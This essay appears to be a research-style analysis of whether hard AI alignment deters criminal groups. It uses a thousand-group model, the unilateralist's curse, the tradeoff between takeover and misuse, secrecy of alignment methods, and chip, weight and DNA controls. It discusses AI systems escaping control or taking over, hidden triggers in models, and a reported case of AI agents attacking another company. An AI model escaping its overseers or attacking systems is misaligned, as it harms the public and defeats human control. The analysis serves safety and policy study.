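Suppose alignment went from fairly easy (p = 0.5) to impossible (p = 0), and consider someone who wants only extinction and for whom trying has a cost of 2. If q is 0.5, the value of trying falls from 7.5 to 5, and they would still go ahead. If q is 0.05, the value falls from 5.25 to 0.5, and they should give up.

The difficulty of alignment does not deter someone who wants only extinction and thinks an escaped AI would probably cause it. It can still deter someone who thinks an escaped AI would probably be too weak, get caught or leave people alone. Fear of an escape can also deter most of the other groups, including those who want to save nature or rule the survivors, unless they believe God or their own cleverness will protect them.

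## Is the world safer if criminals cannot control their AI?

If alignment is difficult, a criminal gang may leave its AI system off, or it may switch the system on anyway and lose control of it. Usually only the first outcome makes other people safer. A system that the gang can't control may harm everyone, which is worse than the bank robberies the gang would have committed with a system it could control.

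People could sometimes be safer if criminals lost control of their AI. The system might be useless but harmless, in which case the crime would fail. A would-be tyrant might also do less harm by losing control of a system than by keeping it. But for ordinary crimes, other people would probably be better off if a gang succeeded than if its system escaped. Whether the difficulty of alignment protects people therefore depends on how many groups it deters and how many go ahead anyway.

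### A thousand groups

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups each have a general AI ready to run. Every group has a 0.5 chance of keeping control, but none knows this. Their estimates of that chance are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Each group expects an escape to be deadly and runs its AI only if its estimate is above 0.91, the threshold from the earlier example of a gang that would gain 10 or lose 100.

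That threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the average estimate, and about 2% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. So about 20 groups switch their systems on, and about 10 of them lose control.

The risk has deterred 980 groups, most of which might have robbed someone if they had been confident they could control their AI. If each escape did about as much damage as a bad computer virus, this would be a fairly good result. But if one escape were enough to kill everyone, it wouldn't matter that 980 groups had held back.

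The groups' estimates are right on average, but all 20 groups that go ahead overestimated their chances by at least 0.41. About six of them feel certain of success (the curve puts their estimates at 1 or higher).

### The most optimistic group decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each do something that would affect everyone, and each decides alone whether it is a good idea. Even if most of them see that it is a bad idea, it will happen if one person misjudges it. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so, thinking that a few "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

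The mathematics is simple. Let V be the true value of the plan, which is negative if the plan is bad. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is less than x. A person wrongly goes ahead if their error is greater than −V, which has probability 1 − F(−V). If N people decide independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

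If V is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. In the AI example, 34 groups would give an even chance that at least one switched its system on.

Bostrom and his colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good, which is not true of criminals. A gang's situation is closer to the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. Similarly, the gang most willing to switch on its AI has probably overestimated the value of doing so, but its mistake harms strangers as well as itself.

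A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what the item is likely to be worth if everyone else thinks it is worth less. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious this should make people when they share the consequences. In their example, a plan is as likely to be good as bad, and the errors in people's estimates are as large as the typical differences between plans. Someone deciding alone should go ahead if their estimate is above 0, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse does not automatically affect every agent, since those who know how fallible they are can act more cautiously.

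Even a selfish gang has a reason to think this way, because it wants to survive. If it knew that 980 similar groups had left their systems off, it should wonder what they had noticed. But criminals work in secret, so the gang probably wouldn't know, and even if it did, it might decide that the others were cowards.

People who care about the common good can also solve the problem by agreeing on who decides. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), points out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting. More practically, it recommends deferring to laws and customs that discourage people from acting alone. A gang that robs banks is already unwilling to defer to such laws and customs.

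### Takeover or misuse?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma that applies to companies and governments as well as gangs. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, and the people who control an aligned one may use it to do the same.

They conclude that this is a tradeoff, not a strict dilemma, because alignment does not by definition force us to accept one catastrophe or the other. The outcome depends partly on whom the system is aligned with. An AGI aligned with one company could serve that company against everyone else, but an AGI aligned with every being whose interests matter morally would leave nobody out. The outcome also depends on how well the system is aligned. Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without letting anyone use the system to seize power.

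In practice, though, they think several current alignment methods probably do increase the risk of misuse. A company might align a model with everyone's interests, but someone else could then cheaply retrain it to serve only their own. Many safety researchers also want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct the systems' goals after training. But anyone who can correct a system's goals can also replace them, so a thief who stole a corrigible system could give it the goal of committing burglary.

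Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that partial alignment might do little to prevent an AI takeover and still make catastrophic misuse much more likely, because a powerful system might need to obey a malicious user only once. They add that alignment methods that work, but not reliably enough, could give people a false sense of safety and make them careless.

Some safety work avoids the tradeoff. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, argues that misuse and misalignment look much the same once an AI agent has started work, whether the harmful idea came from a person or from the AI. The talk gives the example of looking for a hidden trigger that would make a model suddenly change its behaviour. The technical problem is similar whether a person planted the trigger or the model is waiting for its own opportunity. A company that solved it would be better protected against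 both dangers, but a gang could also use the solution to check a stolen model, which would make its crimes less risky for the gang itself.

### From impossible to easy

The example of the thousand groups can also show how the risk might change as alignment gets easier. In this table, the groups' estimates always centre on the true chance of control, and their spread and the threshold of 0.91 stay the same.

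| True chance of control | Groups that try | Groups that lose control | Groups that keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 147 | 44 | 103 |
| 0.8 | 291 | 58 | 233 |
| 0.9 | 480 | 48 | 432 |
| 0.99 | 655 | 7 | 649 |

Successful misuse rises all the way down the table. Escapes rise at first because more groups try, peak when the true chance of control is slightly above 0.8, and then fall as better alignment outweighs the additional attempts. So a moderate improvement in alignment could increase both dangers.

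The total harm depends on how bad an escape is compared with successful misuse. If a successful theft does 1 unit of harm and an escape does 100, the total rises from about 1,000 when the true chance of successful alignment is 0.5 to about 6,100 at 0.8, then falls to about 1,300 at 0.99. If the groups want to do something as bad as an escape, such as starting a pandemic, the total keeps rising as alignment gets easier.

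If one escape would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is the chance of at least one escape. That chance is about 2% when the true chance of control is 0.1, 55% when it is 0.3, and over 99% from 0.5 to 0.99. For the risk to fall below 10% again, alignment would have to fail no more than about once in 6,500 attempts. With this many groups, the difficulty of alignment protects people from extinction only if alignment is very hard and nearly all the groups realise it.

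Several things would change these results:

- **What the groups fear.** If they expected an escape only to send them into hiding, the threshold would be 0.33. Even with a true chance of 0.1, about 125 groups would try and 113 would lose control.
- **How well they judge the risk.** At a true chance of 0.5, halving the spread of the estimates to 0.1 leaves only a 2% chance that any group tries. Increasing it to 0.3 means that about 86 try.
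- **Whether they share a mistake.** If a popular but unreliable method convinced everyone that their chance was 0.2 higher than it was, 147 groups would try at a true chance of 0.5, and about 73 would lose control.
- **Whether they can learn.** If early escapes were small and public, the remaining groups might become more cautious. This wouldn't help if the first escape were fatal.

The table also leaves out people who want extinction. Suppose one such group had an AI that would certainly kill everyone if it obeyed them and would have a 50% chance of doing so if it escaped their control. The risk from that group alone would be 100% if alignment were perfect and 50% if it were impossible. The group's inability to control its AI would halve the risk, but 50% would still be far too high.

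Easy alignment would shift the main danger from overconfident groups to malicious ones, because the most ruthless people may benefit most from perfectly aligned AI. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd, who works on alignment, expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders. He thinks that if nobody stops more people from getting them, whoever attacks first will probably win. Decent people would hesitate to order their AGI to hide, build an army and strike, so someone worse is likely to do it first.

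A reader replied that if whoever attacks first wins so easily, a responsible group could strike first and prevent anyone else from building an AGI. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow this but doubted that responsible people would use them in time. He thinks the world might survive for a while if only a few governments had superintelligent systems, but not if the number kept growing.

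### Should anyone keep alignment methods secret?

If hard alignment restrains criminals, publishing a solution would remove the restraint. Herd wasn't sure he wanted to keep working on alignment until he understood this problem better. Researchers have known about it for years. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that the method it introduces lowers the barrier to training models "that behave in ways their creators intend", including harmful ones.

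The table suggests a case for keeping some control methods secret. Suppose a new method would raise the small groups' chance of control from 0.5 to 0.6. If researchers published it, about 61 groups would try instead of 20, and about 24 would lose control instead of 10. Suppose the method would also lower the chance of losing control from 0.5 to 0.4 for each of five companies that will run their systems regardless. The expected number of companies that lose control would fall only from 2.5 to 2.

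But those 1,000 groups with general AI don't exist yet, while the companies already do and need better methods now. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, and nobody has reported a gang losing control of anything comparable. If a company lost control of a general AI first, what criminals might have done later would matter little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the risk of misuse is enough reason to give up on alignment. Ball and Hackemann (2026), who warned in *Position* about alignment becoming a censor's toolkit, don't want to halt the research either, because they consider it necessary to prevent serious harm.

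Secrecy might not last anyway, because the unilateralist's curse applies to secrets too. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good. The physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet in 1939 when he realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. He changed his mind when war broke out, fearing that Germany was working on a bomb. An AI researcher who feared a rival might do the same.

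Secrecy would also do little to stop a gang that takes a model that a company has already aligned. It would matter most for groups that train their own systems.

There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Companies could share methods privately, though this would make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes in them. Reviewers could also look for dangerous details before publication. Bostrom and colleagues note that a group of scientific journals agreed to do this after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that technical papers on alignment should include a short assessment of how people might misuse the method.

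Some methods are also much less useful to a small group than others. Ball and Hackemann compare filtering a model's training data with adjusting the model after training. Filtering requires training the model from scratch, so only a rich organisation can use it, but a model trained without certain information can't easily supply it. Adjusting a finished model is cheaper and easier to undo. A company that published a better way to filter out information about deadly viruses would therefore help other companies but be of almost no use to a gang.

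Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend work on robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable when someone gives it strange or hostile input. This makes a model harder to trick without teaching anyone how to give it new goals. But a perfectly robust system would also resist correction, so it would keep any bad goals its makers had given it by mistake.

### Limits on chips and model weights

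The fear that their AI might escape would not stop every group, so other restraints would have to stop the rest. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states can deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, but they propose limiting what terrorists can obtain. This second approach is deterrence by denial, so it could work on a suicidal sect as well as on a gang that wants to survive.

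Under their plan, governments would track advanced AI chips, much as they track the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons, by monitoring shipments and requiring chips to report their location. Companies would protect the weights of their best models from theft, and would detect and refuse malicious requests.

Chip tracking works only if general AI needs a lot of chips. Byrnes thinks one gaming card may be enough to run it, and about 130,000 of the model he had in mind had reportedly been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* he warns that if he is right, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless governments use something like totalitarian surveillance. For the same reason, he doubts that regulation, monitoring and "enlightened self-interest" will stop everyone from building a misaligned AGI. If alignment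 is hard, self-interest is supposed to deter people from building AI they can't control, but it becomes less reliable as more people are able to try.

If his critics are right that a system needs around 1,000 cards, the plan looks better. A gang could still rent or smuggle that many, but a gang doing so would be much easier to notice than one person with a gaming PC.

Protecting weights is difficult too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that even the CIA, the National Security Agency, Google and Microsoft have suffered serious security breaches. Once a company has published a model's weights, nobody has to steal them, and the company can't take back the copies or refuse anyone's requests, so the second and third parts of the plan protect only closed models. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the technical measures are the easier part, and that governments would also have to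 enforce export controls and deal with disloyal employees.

### Physical bottlenecks

Some crimes need more than a computer. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA from a company, which can check whether the order matches a known pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this kind of screening as a model for AI companies, but it also limits such crimes directly. It works the same way whether the customer is a thief, a sect or an escaped AI using a false name, no matter how many chips they have.

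Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that making a biological weapon takes laboratory skill and equipment that current chatbots can't supply. They add that governments usually regulate the physical world more strictly than the online one.

Screening for known pathogens may miss a new virus designed by an AI capable of original science. Such an AI might also find a way to make the virus without ordering anything suspicious, and robots might eventually do the laboratory work. Physical checks could help prevent a pandemic, but they don't stop crimes that take place entirely online, such as online theft from a bank.

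### Defence with better AI

People could also use AI systems they control to stop the ones that criminals misuse or lose control of. This only works if the defenders can align their own systems, but if alignment becomes easy for everyone, criminals will have obedient systems too. The defenders would be best off if they could align their systems and small groups could not, which is another argument for sharing some alignment methods privately.

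Even then the defenders would have a disadvantage because, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, a defensive AI has to obey the law. An AI police force could act only after a rogue system had committed a crime, and only in its own country. If an army's AI attacked a computer abroad, it might start a war. A rogue system could break into whatever computers it needed. The defenders would also have some advantages, including legal access to money and staff, public trust and help from the authorities. The post concludes that it is uncertain which side would win.

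Byrnes is more pessimistic. According to a summary of Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), good systems would often fail because attacking is easier than defending, they would have limited resources, and people wouldn't trust them enough. The remaining options may be extreme, such as preventing anyone from building AGI by force, or creating friendly systems that people cannot correct. The second would remove the problem of a hesitant owner, but it would be disastrous if the makers were wrong to think the system was friendly.

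Herd thinks defensive measures could work for months or years against systems roughly as capable as people, but not against a superintelligence that could invent new ways to attack. Those months or years might still be long enough to agree on something better.

The post on offence and defence recommends combining several imperfect defences. Suppose the 20 groups that switch on their systems have to get past three independent defences, each of which stops 80% of attempts. Each group then has a 0.8% chance of getting past all three, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is about 15%. But if each defence protects against a different kind of attack, a group has to get past only one, so its chance rises to 20% and the chance that at least one group succeeds rises to about 99%.
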